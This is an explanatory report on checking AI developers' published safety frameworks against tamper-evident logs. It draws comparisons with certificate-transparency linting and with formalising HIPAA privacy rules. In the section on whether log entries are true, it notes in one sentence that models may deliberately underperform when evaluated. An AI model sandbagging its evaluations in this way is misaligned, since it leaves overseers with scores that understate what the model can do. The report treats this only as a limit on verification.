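# Checking AI developers' safety rules from log entries alone

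## Rules, logs and what a monitor can test

A safety framework is a document describing how an AI developer will assess and limit severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, from its most capable models. The first appeared in September 2023. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but since January 2026 California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

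Outsiders have few ways to tell whether a developer follows its framework. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues for inspection by independent auditors with "deep, secure access to non-public information". A much narrower option is for the developer to record each required step in a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Anyone could then check the log by computer, much as outsiders already check the certificates that identify websites. This works only for obligations that can be restated as conditions on log entries, and many obligations in the frameworks are hard to restate this way.

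### The steps a framework requires

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the "if-then commitment" as a key part of the frameworks. In such a commitment, the developer agrees to take certain measures if a model has a certain dangerous capability. The event or finding that makes an obligation apply is its trigger. An inconclusive finding can be a trigger. In 2025, for example, some developers strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out that further testing would show a new model to be over a threshold.

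Typically, the developer first evaluates the model and rates its risk. It then adds safeguards against misuse and against theft of the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and assesses the risk that remains. Someone with authority approves the release, and the developer then releases the model and reports what it found. Individual frameworks omit some of these steps. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that all twelve frameworks cover safeguards for deployment and some form of accountability, nine set out when or how often evaluations must happen, and eight give conditions for halting development.

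Whether a program can check a step depends on how the step is worded. OpenAI's framework holds back models that reach its High capability threshold "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". A program can check the order of events that "until" requires, provided that the log records both events. It cannot check "sufficiently", because someone has to interpret the word before the rule can be applied. At most, the log can hold an entry in which a named person states that the risks are now small enough. That entry is evidence that the person reached this conclusion, but it does not establish that the conclusion was right.

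Developers also revise their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes to these frameworks, compares two passages from Anthropic. The earlier one commits the company to pausing scaling or delaying deployment whenever its safety procedures fall behind. In the later one, the company promises to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needs a level of safeguards called ASL-3 before the company can provide them. A test for a pause fits only the earlier passage, so every test has to specify which version of the framework it applies.

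### A log and its readers

A log here is a time-ordered record that accepts new entries and in which any removal or change is detectable. An entry is one signed statement with a type, a time, a model identifier and other fields as needed. A monitor is a person or program that reads the log and tests rules against it, with no other access to the developer. The tests are predicates, conditions on entries that a computer can evaluate without interpreting anything.

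Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, designed a log of this kind and built a small working version. Its entries cover technical events, such as an evaluation or a completed deployment, and human decisions, such as an approval or a waiver of a normal control. Each entry also carries two hashes, its own and the previous entry's. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file or text, and in practice any change to the input produces a different string. Each entry's own hash is computed from its content and the previous entry's hash. If someone edits the third entry, its recomputed hash will no longer match the one stored in the fourth, so a program that recomputes the chain will detect the change.

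If the developer holds the only copy of a hash chain, it could edit an entry and recompute every hash after it. Outsiders therefore need to hold some of the hashes, and Ojewale and colleagues suggest anchoring the record in an external timestamping or transparency service. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026), an internet standard, describes such a service. The service registers a signed statement in an append-only log and returns a receipt, a cryptographic proof that the statement is in the log. The standard's examples of statements from the software industry include test results and release approvals.

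The log below belongs to an invented model, Heron.

| No. | Time (UTC, 2026) | Type | Model hash | Signer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March, 09:00 | Framework | none | Policy office | Version 3 takes effect; document hash d40a |
| 2 | 6 April, 14:00 | Evaluation | 7c1e | Evaluation team | Biology test: 41 out of 100 |
| 3 | 8 April, 11:00 | Evaluation | 7c1e | Evaluation team | Harmful-answer rate: 0.03 |
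| 4 | 10 April, 15:00 | Rating | 7c1e | Head of safety committee | Tier: medium |
| 5 | 13 April, 10:00 | Safeguard | 7c1e | Security team | Misuse filter active |
| 6 | 15 April, 16:00 | Approval | 7c1e | Chief safety officer | Public release approved |
| 7 | 17 April, 10:00 | Release | 7c1e | Deployment team | Public access open |
| 8 | 11 May, 12:00 | Report | 7c1e | Policy office | Tier: medium; document hash 9b3f |

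Each time shows when the log accepted the entry. The model hash is computed from the weights, so a retrained Heron would have a different hash even if the developer kept the name. The hash is shortened here to four characters. Entries 4 and 6 record judgments.

### Four kinds of rule

Logical notation makes the rules exact. The symbol ∀ means "for every", ∃ means "there is", ∧ means "and", and → means "if the left side holds, so does the right". Release(m, t) means that the log contains an entry of type Release for model m at time t, and the other entry types are written the same way.

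An order rule requires one event to come before another. For every release of model m at time t, there is an approval of m at an earlier time s:

`∀m ∀t: Release(m, t) → ∃s (s < t ∧ Approval(m, s))`

Heron passes because entry 6 precedes entry 7 by almost two days. If entry 6 had carried the hash 52b9, the rule would fail, because the log would still contain an approval before the release, but for different weights. The difference between 52b9 and 7c1e might be a trivial repair or a month of further training, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two. Ojewale and colleagues give a nearly identical example rule that also requires the approval to be "in scope", so that permission for a small pilot would not cover a public launch. Whoever writes the rule also has to decide whether a waiver can replace an approval.

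A deadline rule requires an event to follow another within a stated time. For every release there is a report on the same model within 30 days:

`∀m ∀t: Release(m, t) → ∃u (t ≤ u ≤ t + 30 days ∧ Report(m, u))`

The report on Heron came after 24 days. If entry 8 had arrived on 20 May, the delay would have been 33 days, which would have broken the rule.

A presence rule requires a certain record to exist and to contain certain fields. Here every report must name a risk tier, and Tier(m, u, k) means that the report on m at time u has the value k in its tier field:

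`∀m ∀u: Report(m, u) → ∃k Tier(m, u, k)`

Entry 8 has "medium" in that field. If the policy office had left it blank, the log would violate the rule even though entry 4 records the tier, because the rule concerns what the report contains.

A threshold rule requires a recorded number to stay above or below a limit. Every harmful-answer rate x in the log must be below 0.05:

`∀m ∀t ∀x: HarmRate(m, t, x) → x < 0.05`

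Heron's rate is 0.03. Change entry 3 to 0.07 and the rule fails.

The threshold rule has a weakness that is easy to miss. A developer who never enters a harmful-answer rate cannot break it, because a condition on every recorded rate holds automatically when there are none. A better version ties the number to the release:

`∀m ∀t: Release(m, t) → ∃s ∃x (s < t ∧ HarmRate(m, s, x) ∧ x < 0.05)`

Now a missing test counts as a failure, but a developer could run the test five times, fail four and still comply by passing the fifth. Requiring at least one test and a pass on every test would prevent this. However, a developer who found a problem, fixed it without changing the weights (with a better filter, for example) and tested again would then break the rule. It is often unclear which version the drafters of a framework meant by an English sentence such as "the rate must be below 5% before release".

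### Satisfied, violated or undetermined

In computer science, runtime verification means checking recorded behaviour against a formal rule. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, define three possible results for a record that is still growing. The result is true if every possible continuation would satisfy the rule, false if none would, and inconclusive otherwise. They argue that a monitor with only two results would mislead, because it would have to call an unfinished record either a success or a failure. In this report, the verdicts satisfied, violated and undetermined correspond to true, false and inconclusive.

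Their own example is the order rule "not p until init", which forbids any event of type p before a program has started up. Replacing p with release and init with approval gives the order rule for Heron's first release. A monitor that reads the log on 14 April finds neither event, so the verdict is undetermined. Once entry 6, the approval, is in the log, the verdict is satisfied and no later entry can change it. If entry 7, the release, had come first, the verdict would be violated, and a later approval would not change that.

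The deadline rule takes longer to settle. On 1 May Heron is public, the log contains no report, and 16 days remain, so the verdict on this release is undetermined. The verdict changes to satisfied when entry 8 arrives on 11 May. Without entry 8, it would change to violated just after 10:00 on 17 May.

Under the definition by Bauer and colleagues, a rule that must hold "for every release" can never be judged true while the log is open, because the next release might break it. The practical solution is to judge each release separately and call the general rule violated as soon as one release violates it.

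A verdict can also be undetermined because the monitor has not seen all the existing records, rather than because it depends on future events. This matters most when the monitor is checking for an absence, since it needs the whole log to conclude that no report exists. transparency.dev's *Transparency Logs*, a guide to checking logs of this type, advises anyone verifying the entries to download every one at least once, because an ordinary log cannot prove that a search has returned all the matches. A monitor with only press releases and published reports can usually conclude only that nobody has published an approval, which leaves open whether one exists.

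### Why a deadline changes what a log can refute

Suppose the developer had promised to publish a report on Heron "eventually", and by 2036 there is still no report. On a literal reading, the developer has not broken the promise, because it could publish the report the next day.

Alpern and Schneider (1985) gave this difference its standard mathematical form in *Defining Liveness*. They were writing about computer programs, and "safety" in their paper is a technical term unrelated to the dangers of AI. A safety property prohibits some "bad thing", which, if it happens, happens at an identifiable point. A liveness property requires some "good thing" to happen at some time, and after any finite record it can still happen.

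Applied to logs, the definitions run as follows. Let σ be a log continued for ever, let σᵢ be its first i entries, and let P be the set of all endless logs that obey the rule. Then P is a safety property if every σ outside P has some beginning σᵢ that is already beyond repair, meaning that σᵢ followed by any continuation β is also outside P:

`σ ∉ P → ∃i ∀β: σᵢβ ∉ P`

P is a liveness property if every finite log α, however bad it looks, has some continuation β that puts it right:

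`∀α ∃β: αβ ∈ P`

Heron's order rule is a safety property, because an unapproved release breaks it and no later event can repair that. "The developer will eventually publish a report on Heron" is a liveness property. A log can confirm it if the report arrives, but can never refute it. A log can neither confirm nor refute the general promise that every release will eventually have a report. *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule of the same form, "every request is eventually followed by a grant", as its example of one that no monitor can settle. A monitor can't refute the rule because a missing grant may still come, and can't confirm it because a later request may never get one.

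Adding "within 30 days" means the developer can no longer comply by reporting at any later time, because once the thirtieth day has passed without a report, no later entry can make the report punctual. Henzinger (1992) observed in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that a response within a fixed time has many characteristics of a safety property, although an unbounded response is a classic case of liveness. This is because time passes whether or not anything happens. If Heron's log stopped at entry 7, the entries alone would not establish that 17 May had passed, so the monitor needs a trustworthy clock and a dated confirmation from the log's operator that entry 7 is still the latest.

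Many real obligations mix the two types. If a developer promises not to release Heron before approval and to report on it eventually, a finite log can refute the first part but not the second. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P can be split into a safety property and a liveness property. Their proof starts from the smallest safety property that contains P, which consists of every endless log whose finite beginnings could each be continued in a way that obeys P. This safety property is the useful part for a monitor, because a finite log refutes P exactly when it refutes the safety property. If a framework promises only that something will eventually happen, the safety property allows every log.

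### Whether the entries are true, and whether the rule helps

A verdict shows only whether the log entries satisfy the rule, not whether the entries are true or whether the rule makes anyone safer.

The log's cryptography protects entries only after somebody has written them, so it can't show whether the evaluation team measured 0.03 or made it up. As transparency.dev puts it, "Lies can also be recorded in logs". Birkholz and colleagues accept that transparency will not prevent dishonest issuers of statements, but they expect it to hold those issuers accountable. How accountable they are depends on who could catch the lie. Trillian's *Claimant Model*, from the documentation for an open-source log program, defines four roles: a claimant makes a claim, a believer acts on it, a verifier can find out whether it is true, and an arbiter deals with false claims. For a website's certificate, the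 verifier is the domain's owner, who knows whether they asked for it.

Some claims have no independent verifier. Blauzvern, in *The Architecture of Accountability*, compares bank transactions, which the account holder can check, with a list of meals that somebody keeps for a nutritionist, and puts three question marks where the meals' verifier would be named. Heron's entries vary in how easily outsiders can check them. Any member of the public could notice that the model was available before 17 April. The harmful-answer rate is more like the meal list, because checking it requires the weights and the test questions, and the developer may be the only party with both. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates self-reported evaluation results as giving "very little confidence" on their own.

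Hardware could supply some of the missing confidence. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, ran safety tests inside a sealed part of a processor that the machine's operator cannot read or interfere with. The hardware signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the result, which is then published in a public log. Such an entry would show that these weights scored 0.03 on this test, as long as one trusts the hardware's maker. The prototype used a small model, a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments), compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor. The team expected suitable graphics processors to cut the overhead to perhaps five times. The method does not extend to entries 4 and 6, which record what people concluded.

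A rule may protect nobody even if every log entry about it is true. The limit of 0.05 means little if the test questions are easy, or if the evaluators did not try hard to draw out what the model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that seven of the twelve frameworks commit to evaluating models at their full capabilities. Schnabl and colleagues mention that models may also intentionally underperform when evaluated, so a genuine score can still be too low. The order rule has a similar limit. Ojewale and colleagues point out that an audit trail establishes the order of events but not whether one caused another. The chief safety officer approved Heron five days after the rating, but a monitor cannot tell from the log whether the officer had read it.

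## Web certificates: what the public log shows and what it hides

Before a browser sends private data to a website, it has to check that the encryption key it received belongs to that site. It does this with a certificate, a signed file that ties a public key to a domain name such as example.com. Organisations called certificate authorities issue these files after checking that the applicant controls the domain. Each browser has a list of authorities whose signatures it accepts.

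Any certificate authority that a browser trusts can issue a certificate for any website. In 2025 Cloudflare, a network company that runs some of the certificate logs, compared this to a castle with 150 doors. In 2011 attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar, forged a certificate for Google's domain and used it to impersonate Gmail to users in Iran. Google caught the forgery through pinning, where software accepts only keys it already knows, but pinning does not scale to the whole web. In 2013 a Google team developed Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for certificates. By 2025 the logs had accepted more than 17 billion certificates.

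### The entry is the certificate

According to the Certificate Transparency project's guide, the authority first creates a precertificate, which has the same contents as the planned certificate plus a marker that makes browsers reject it. The authority sends this file to several logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the file, usually within 24 hours. The authority then puts the timestamps into the final certificate. Chrome and Safari require at least two timestamps, so an authority gains little by keeping a certificate out of the logs.

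The CA/Browser Forum, a voluntary organisation of certificate authorities and browser makers, sets out the rules for certificates in its *Latest Baseline Requirements*. A precertificate must be identical to the matching certificate apart from the marker and the timestamps, and anyone may treat it as evidence that the certificate exists. *Last Week's Let's Encrypt Downtime* (2023), a commentary on an outage at a large authority, explains that without the second rule, an authority caught with a bad precertificate could claim it never issued the real certificate, as some have tried to do.

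Each entry in a certificate log is the certificate itself, which is what the rules govern. If a rule limits a certificate's lifetime to 200 days, the monitor reads the start and end dates from the same fields that a browser will read. This is the main difference from a log of AI safety steps, where the monitor has only somebody's statement of Heron's harmful-answer rate. Certificates can be logged in full because they are small files that websites send to every visitor anyway. A developer is unlikely to publish Heron's weights, and most of its obligations concern tests, approvals and reports, which the weights do not contain.

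### Turning clauses into tests

A linter is a program that checks a file against a list of rules. Kumar, Wang and colleagues introduced ZLint, a widely used linter for certificates, in *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild* (2018). They went through the Baseline Requirements and RFC 5280, the internet standard for certificates, and wrote 220 small tests. One clause reads "Certificates MUST be of type X.509 v3". The matching test returns an error if the value in the version field is not 3, and a pass otherwise. If a clause says SHOULD instead of MUST, a breach produces a warning. Each test also has an effective date, so ZLint does not apply a rule to certificates issued before that date.

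The limit on lifetimes is a threshold rule. For a certificate c issued from 15 March 2026 until 14 March 2027, it is:

`∀c: notAfter(c) − notBefore(c) + 1 second ≤ 200 × 86,400 seconds`

The extra second is there because RFC 5280 counts both the first and the last second as part of the lifetime. A certificate that starts at midnight on 1 June 2026 passes if it ends at 23:59:59 on 17 December, but fails if it ends one second later. The limit will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and to 47 days in March 2029. The authority writes the start date itself, so the test is reliable only if that date is accurate.

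A presence rule covers the field for the site's name. Every website certificate must contain at least one domain name or internet address in a field called the subject alternative name. With ∨ for "or", the test is:

`∀c ∃n: DomainName(c, n) ∨ Address(c, n)`

The third example, the serial number, is only partly testable. It must be greater than zero and less than 2¹⁵⁹, which a linter can check at once:

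`∀c: 0 < Serial(c) < 2¹⁵⁹`

The same clause requires the number to contain at least 64 bits of output from a cryptographic random number generator. The finished number looks much the same whether or not the authority produced it that way.

Some clauses have no test. The version of the Requirements in force since June 2026 obliges authorities to make additional checks on "High Risk Certificate Requests" "as reasonably necessary". No certificate field corresponds to that phrase. The CA/Browser Forum's latest release, dated 2 December 2026, is titled "Remove High Risk language from TLS BR and EVG".

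### Error rates from 2012 to 2017

Kumar and colleagues ran ZLint on 240 million certificates that browsers trusted, from a database that combined the public logs with scans of the internet. They counted a certificate as misissued if it produced at least one error.

| Year of issue | Certificates | With errors | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 2.3 million | 287,454 | 12.4% |
| 2013 | 2.9 million | 240,943 | 8.4% |
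| 2014 | 3.6 million | 101,631 | 2.9% |
| 2015 | 7.0 million | 35,419 | 0.5% |
| 2016 | 50 million | 24,008 | 0.04% |
| 2017 | 102 million | 23,207 | 0.02% |

The share of bad certificates fell about 600-fold, but their number fell only about twelvefold. Much of the drop in the share came from new, nearly error-free certificates. Of the 61 million certificates valid on 23 July 2017, three organisations had signed 80%, with almost no errors. The largest, the non-profit authority Let's Encrypt, had made errors in 13 of 37 million. Nearly half of all issuing organisations had made errors in at least 10% of their certificates, and most of these organisations were small. GoDaddy had the most faulty certificates, 38,215. Almost all of them dated from late 2012 and early 2013 and lacked the subject alternative name, so a single check for that field would have caught them.

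Format errors would be more useful to a monitor if they predicted serious misconduct. Among the 16 organisations with more than 100,000 certificates, Kumar and colleagues found a correlation of 0.71 between the error rate and a browser's decision to withdraw trust. However, the organisations that lost trust belonged to only two companies, and the correlation disappeared across all authorities. They recommended using lint results to decide where to look more closely, and did not want browsers to punish authorities on those results alone. They also saw a slight risk that authorities would learn to pass the linter while neglecting larger problems.

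The linter also produced errors. According to an erratum to *Tracking Certificate Misissuance in the Wild*, a bug in a software library and a faulty length check had wrongly put several authorities on the lists of worst offenders. Two of those authorities were able to point out the errors because the tests and the certificates were public.

Authorities now have to lint certificates before signing them. The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC-75* (2024) introduced the rule after numerous incidents of authorities breaking technical requirements. All 25 voting authorities and all three voting browser makers supported it, and the rule became binding on 15 March 2025. During the drafting, one participant in the mailing-list discussion *Ballot SC-75* (2024) asked whether an authority could comply by running a linter and ignoring every finding, and suggested an explicit duty to stop issuance after an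 error. The current clause requires a linting process but doesn't include that explicit duty, although issuing a faulty certificate would still break other rules.

The log doesn't show whether an authority ran a linter, but this hardly matters, because a monitor can run one on the logged certificate and get the same result.

### One second too long

In 2021 Let's Encrypt promised in its policy document that its certificates would last 90 days. On 8 June a member of the public, Jesper Kristensen, emailed the authority about a discrepancy. According to the incident report *Let's Encrypt*, which jaas (2021) filed for the authority on Mozilla's public bug tracker, the software set each certificate to end exactly 2,160 hours after it started. Since the first and last seconds both count, each certificate lasted 7,776,001 seconds instead of the 7,776,000 in 90 days.

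The error affected every unexpired certificate from Let's Encrypt, about 185 million. Engineers corrected the software nine hours after the email. Every certificate's lifetime was well under the industry's limit, which was then 398 days.

Let's Encrypt had run ZLint at two stages of its process, but ZLint tested for the industry's limit and not for Let's Encrypt's own promise of 90 days. Its calculation also left out the extra second, so a certificate of 398 days and one second would have passed. Anyone could have found the violation from a single certificate, the policy document and a careful reading of RFC 5280, but apparently nobody did in more than five years. According to Google Trust Services (2021), Google's certificate authority, another authority named KIR reported the same mistake in May 2021. Google's engineers also found it in September, when they saw that their lists of revoked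 certificates were valid for ten days plus one second.

The Baseline Requirements call for revocation within five days if a certificate breaks the authority's own policy document. Let's Encrypt decided not to revoke the certificates because their lifetimes were only about 23% of the permitted maximum. A critic on Mozilla's tracker replied that the rules required revocation anyway and that Let's Encrypt had not supplied the analysis Mozilla asks for in such cases. A participant in the mailing-list thread *Treating timestamps as instants or intervals* (2021) called the affair "compliance bingo" and compared it to patching mouse holes in a barn that lacks a wall.

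Let's Encrypt also changed its policy document from 90 days to "less than 100 days". One commenter on the incident report worried that treating such slips as violations would encourage certificate authorities to write vague policies. The new promise is looser, but it still contains a number that a linter can test. An AI developer under the same pressure could remove the numbers from its safety framework.

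### Sixty-three random bits

Random serial numbers protect against an attack in which a forger prepares two certificates with the same hash and gets an authority to sign the harmless one. Preparing the pair is much harder if the forger cannot predict the serial number, so the Baseline Requirements call for 64 random bits.

In early 2019, people discussing whether Mozilla should trust a certificate authority called DarkMatter noticed that the serial numbers on its certificates were all exactly 64 bits long. Caudill (2019) explains in *TLS* why this was suspicious. Serial numbers must be positive, and in the certificate format, a number whose first bit is 1 counts as negative unless an extra byte precedes it. DarkMatter's software, EJBCA, drew 64 random bits and drew again if the first was 1. The first bit was therefore always 0, which left 63 random bits and halved the number of possible serial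 numbers.

A single certificate can't establish this breach, because half of all serial numbers generated by a correct method have a first bit of 0. The probability that n such numbers in a row all start with 0 is 2⁻ⁿ, which for 20 certificates is about one in a million. A monitor with thousands of certificates from one authority, all starting with 0, can be practically certain of a breach, but no finite set of them strictly contradicts the rule. To get a verdict of "violated", someone would have to replace the rule with a statistical one, such as "no 40 consecutive serial numbers may all start with 0", and accept a tiny risk of a false accusation.

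Apple and Google both missed the problem by looking at certificates one at a time. Apple's *DigiCert* (2019), an incident report, counts 877,253 affected website certificates since September 2016. Apple's checking software had raised alerts about the serial numbers, but staff judged them mistaken and switched them off in April 2017. Google had 100,836 affected certificates, and its internal audits had examined samples. Hurst (2019), in *Google Trust Services*, wrote that finding the fault would have required comparing serial numbers across more certificates.

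GoDaddy's count of affected certificates depended on how one read the rule, even though the rule specified an exact number of bits. Reynolds (2019), in *GoDaddy*, first reported more than 1.8 million. After further discussion of the clause, the company lowered the figure to about 12,000, and then to zero. Its software had rejected any number whose first eight bits were all 0, which leaves 255 of 256 possible values for those bits and about 63.994 bits of randomness in total. GoDaddy argued that it had used 64 bits of output from a random number generator, as the text required. A statistical analysis of its certificates found no sign of a breach, and Mozilla's reviewers closed the case without further action, although they thought the method non-compliant. Caudill had made a similar point about EJBCA, whose method seems to comply on a first reading. The objection to it appears only in the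 public discussion that preceded the rule.

The danger was small in every case. The attack needs a weak hash function. All website certificates then used the SHA-2 family, and Caudill knew of no flaw in it that would allow the attack. Apple rated the security risk as low and the risk of sudden revocation as high, because replacing certificates in a hurry would have interrupted its services. It had five days to revoke the certificates, but revoked the last of them in July 2019, four months after that deadline.

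### What the certificate leaves out

Rules about format apply to the certificate itself. As evidence of who controls a website, however, the certificate is only the authority's statement that the holder of a certain key controls a certain domain. Kumar and colleagues note that a linter cannot determine whether the authority validated the domain correctly.

A log entry does not show whether the domain's owner asked for the certificate. SSLMate, a company that sells certificates and monitoring, lists cases from 2015 in which the fields alone would have given no warning. A researcher obtained a certificate for a university's domain from the authority WoSign by exploiting the way it checked who controlled a domain. The Chinese authority CNNIC gave the company MCS Holdings the power to issue certificates, and MCS used it to forge some for Google's domains. A monitor can list every certificate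 for a domain and alert the owner within about a day, but the owner has to identify which are genuine.

The entry also doesn't show how the authority checked that the applicant controlled the domain. The Baseline Requirements permit several methods, such as asking the applicant to publish a random value in the domain's public settings. An authority may also reuse a check that is up to 200 days old. Slashdot reported in a news item on Chrome's rules that attackers had repeatedly exploited a weakness in domain validation, and that one attack caused direct losses of about $2 million. Since March 2025, authorities have had to repeat the check from several places on the internet.

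Authorities record these checks in private audit logs, which they must show to their auditors but not to the public. Until this year, the Requirements made them record the method and the "relevant" version of the rules. In *Voting Period Begins*, Gable (2026) objected that nobody was sure which version this meant or where the record belonged. The replacement rule, binding since 15 July 2026, requires authorities to record in the audit log the information they were checking and the method they used. Gable dropped the version number because the time of the check already determines which rules applied. These audit logs resemble AI safety logs much more closely than the public certificate logs do, because their entries are the authorities' own statements about what they did.

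The log also lacks the domain's authorization records. An owner can publish a CAA record, which names the authorities that may issue certificates for the domain. An authority must read this record before issuing a certificate, and then has eight hours to issue it, or longer if the record's settings allow. A monitor that finds the certificate a week later can look up the record, but the owner may have changed it since. Unless somebody saved a copy around the time of issuance, the monitor can't determine whether the authority followed this rule.

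The revocation deadlines indicate how serious the Forum considers each kind of breach. An authority has 24 hours to revoke a certificate if the owner reports that the request was unauthorised, if the domain check was unreliable, or if the authority mishandled the CAA record. It has five days for most other breaches of the Requirements, including the extra second and the missing bit. Anyone can prove a format error, such as the extra second, from the log alone. To prove that a certificate was unauthorised, a monitor needs the owner's word, the authority's private records or a saved copy of the domain's settings, none of which is in the log.

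## Health privacy and data protection law turned into log checks

Hospitals and companies log much of what they do with personal data, and privacy laws set conditions on those actions. In the United States, the Privacy Rule under HIPAA, a 1996 health insurance law, governs when a hospital may pass on a patient's health information. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has governed most uses of personal data since May 2018. Computer scientists have translated large parts of both laws into predicates and identified the parts that no program could decide. Like the private audit logs of certificate authorities, the logs they had in mind contain an organisation's own statements about what it did.

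### HIPAA as a formula

DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Logical Specification of the GLBA and HIPAA Privacy Laws*, translated all 84 HIPAA clauses about transmitting health information into logical formulas with times attached, much like the rules for Heron. Datta, Blocki and colleagues, in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, explain how the clauses fit together. Some are permissions: a hospital may disclose health information for treatment. Others are restrictions: it must have the patient's authorisation before it discloses psychotherapy notes, with a few exceptions. A disclosure complies if it meets at least one of the permissions that apply to it and all of the restrictions. With P for permissions and R for restrictions, the whole law has the form:

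`(P₁ ∨ P₂ ∨ … ∨ Pₙ) ∧ (R₁ ∧ R₂ ∧ … ∧ Rₖ)`

Each clause is built from conditions that state one fact each, such as "Alice was a physician on 15 September 2011". A program can look that up in a staff database, but it cannot look up whether a hospital believed something or whether a quick reply was feasible. The researchers call conditions of the second kind subjective and include them in the formulas as named blanks for a person to fill in.

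*A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) presents a procedure called reduce for checking a log against such formulas. The procedure takes a rule and a log and returns a shorter rule that contains only the conditions the log leaves open. If no conditions are open, it returns "true" or "false".

### One disclosure, step by step

Section 164.512(f)(4) of HIPAA, which Datta and colleagues quote, lets a hospital alert the police to a patient's death if the hospital suspects that a crime may have caused it. Suppose that no other permission applies and no restriction is at issue. In a simplified form, the rule is then:

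`∀h ∀r ∀m ∀d ∀t: Send(h, r, m, t) ∧ About(m, d) → Officer(r, t) ∧ Dead(d, t) ∧ Purpose(m, alert) ∧ Suspects(h, d, t)`

If a hospital sends someone a message about a person, the recipient must be a law enforcement official, the person must have died, the message must be labelled as an alert about the death, and the hospital must suspect a crime.

The log comes from an invented hospital, Northgate. The hospital recorded the death of a patient named Cole at 08:20 on 4 May and sent a message, M1, to someone named Reyes at 10:05. The message has a tag with Cole's name and a label giving its purpose as a death alert.

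The program starts with the left side of the arrow. It searches the log for messages that Northgate sent, because it can't try the infinitely many possible messages. Garg and colleagues restrict the form of the rules to guarantee that this search ends. Here the program finds one match, in which h is Northgate, r is Reyes, m is M1, d is Cole and t is 10:05.

Next, the program puts these values into the right side and looks up each condition. Dead is true because of the 08:20 entry, and Purpose is true because of the label. Officer is unknown, since Northgate's log doesn't include a list of police staff. Suspects is unknown because it is subjective. True conditions joined by "and" can be dropped, which leaves:

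`Officer(Reyes, 10:05) ∧ Suspects(Northgate, Cole, 10:05) ∧ φ′`

The last part, φ′, is the original rule for every message except M1. The program keeps it because the log may later show other messages.

Suppose Northgate then obtains the police staff list and runs the program again on the shorter rule. If Reyes was an officer, the only open question about M1 is whether Northgate suspected a crime, which a human auditor has to answer. If Reyes was a journalist, Officer is false, so the whole formula is false and the verdict is "violated". Nobody needs to find out what Northgate suspected in that case.

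A log can show that a rule was broken even if one of the rule's conditions is subjective, as long as a condition joined to it by "and" is false. If the conditions are joined by "or", the log can show that the rule was followed as long as the other condition is true. Garg and colleagues give the example of a rule allowing a disclosure if the recipient is the patient's doctor and the purpose is treatment, or if the patient consented earlier. If the log records that consent, the disclosure was allowed whatever its purpose.

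Garg and colleagues proved that the procedure always finishes and that the shorter rule gives the same verdict as the original on every later version of the log. They also proved that the output keeps a specific condition only if the log did not show whether it was true.

### Missing entries and conditions no entry can settle

Both open conditions in the Northgate example produced the verdict "undetermined", but for different reasons. The Officer condition was open because an entry was missing. The information existed elsewhere, and once Northgate obtained it, the program settled the condition without help. An entry can also be missing because the event has not happened yet, such as a reply that is not yet due, or because it happened and nobody recorded it.

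The word "suspects" was open because no ordinary record of events settles what somebody believed. Northgate could have logged a doctor's signed note of the suspicion before sending M1. The note would be good evidence because the clause requires only a suspicion, even a mistaken one. A signed note is weaker evidence for a word like "feasible", which depends on the hospital's circumstances as well as on what its staff thought of them.

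A missing entry proves a violation only if the log is complete, as with a missing report on Heron. In another example from Garg and colleagues, A sends B, who is not C's doctor, a message about C's medication, and the log contains no consent from C. The correct verdict is "undetermined" unless someone guarantees that the log is complete up to the time of the audit.

One sentence can contain both kinds of condition. Garg and colleagues translated a rule that an organisation must answer a person's request for their own records "at the earliest feasible time, but not later than 30 days after the request". In their example, Alice asks on day 3 and Bob from the records department replies on day 11. The program confirms that the reply came within 30 days. It returns three questions for a person: whether the message really contained Alice's records, whether a reply was infeasible on day 3, and whether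 it was infeasible on day 7. Day 7 comes up only because the log has an entry for that day. If the log had more entries between the request and the reply, the auditor would have more questions to answer about the same delay.

*Privacy through Accountability*, a set of slides about the same project, gives an example in which the program leaves harder questions unanswered. A hospital tells the police the date it treated Bob, in order to identify a bank robber. The program does not settle whether identifying a bank robber counts as identifying a criminal, whether Bob's earlier statement was an admission of a crime, or whether the hospital believed that the crime had caused serious harm. A lawyer might need longer to answer these questions than to read the log entries.

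### How much of HIPAA a program could decide

The 84 clauses contain 881 conditions in the researchers' translation. Garg and colleagues counted how many of them a program could decide.

| Who can decide the condition | Conditions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| A program, with the law as written | 303 | 34% |
| A program, after changes such as standard message formats | 402 | 46% |
| Only a person | 176 | 20% |

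With those changes, a program could decide every condition in 17 clauses, at least 80% of the conditions in another 24, and at least half in 29 more. It could decide none of the conditions in six clauses, five of which consist of a single subjective condition.

The increase from 34% to 80% depends on what the new formats contain. In the examples by Garg and colleagues, the sender tags each message with the people it concerns and the kinds of information it holds. The program then checks the tag, which the researchers acknowledge may not match the message. For some conditions, then, standardisation only lets the program check what the sender wrote about the message, so the sender's honesty matters as much as it does for Heron's harmful-answer rate.

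The shares also give every condition equal weight, so a clause that a hospital uses a hundred times a day counts the same as one it uses once a year. Garg and colleagues say a better estimate would need real data on how often each clause comes up.

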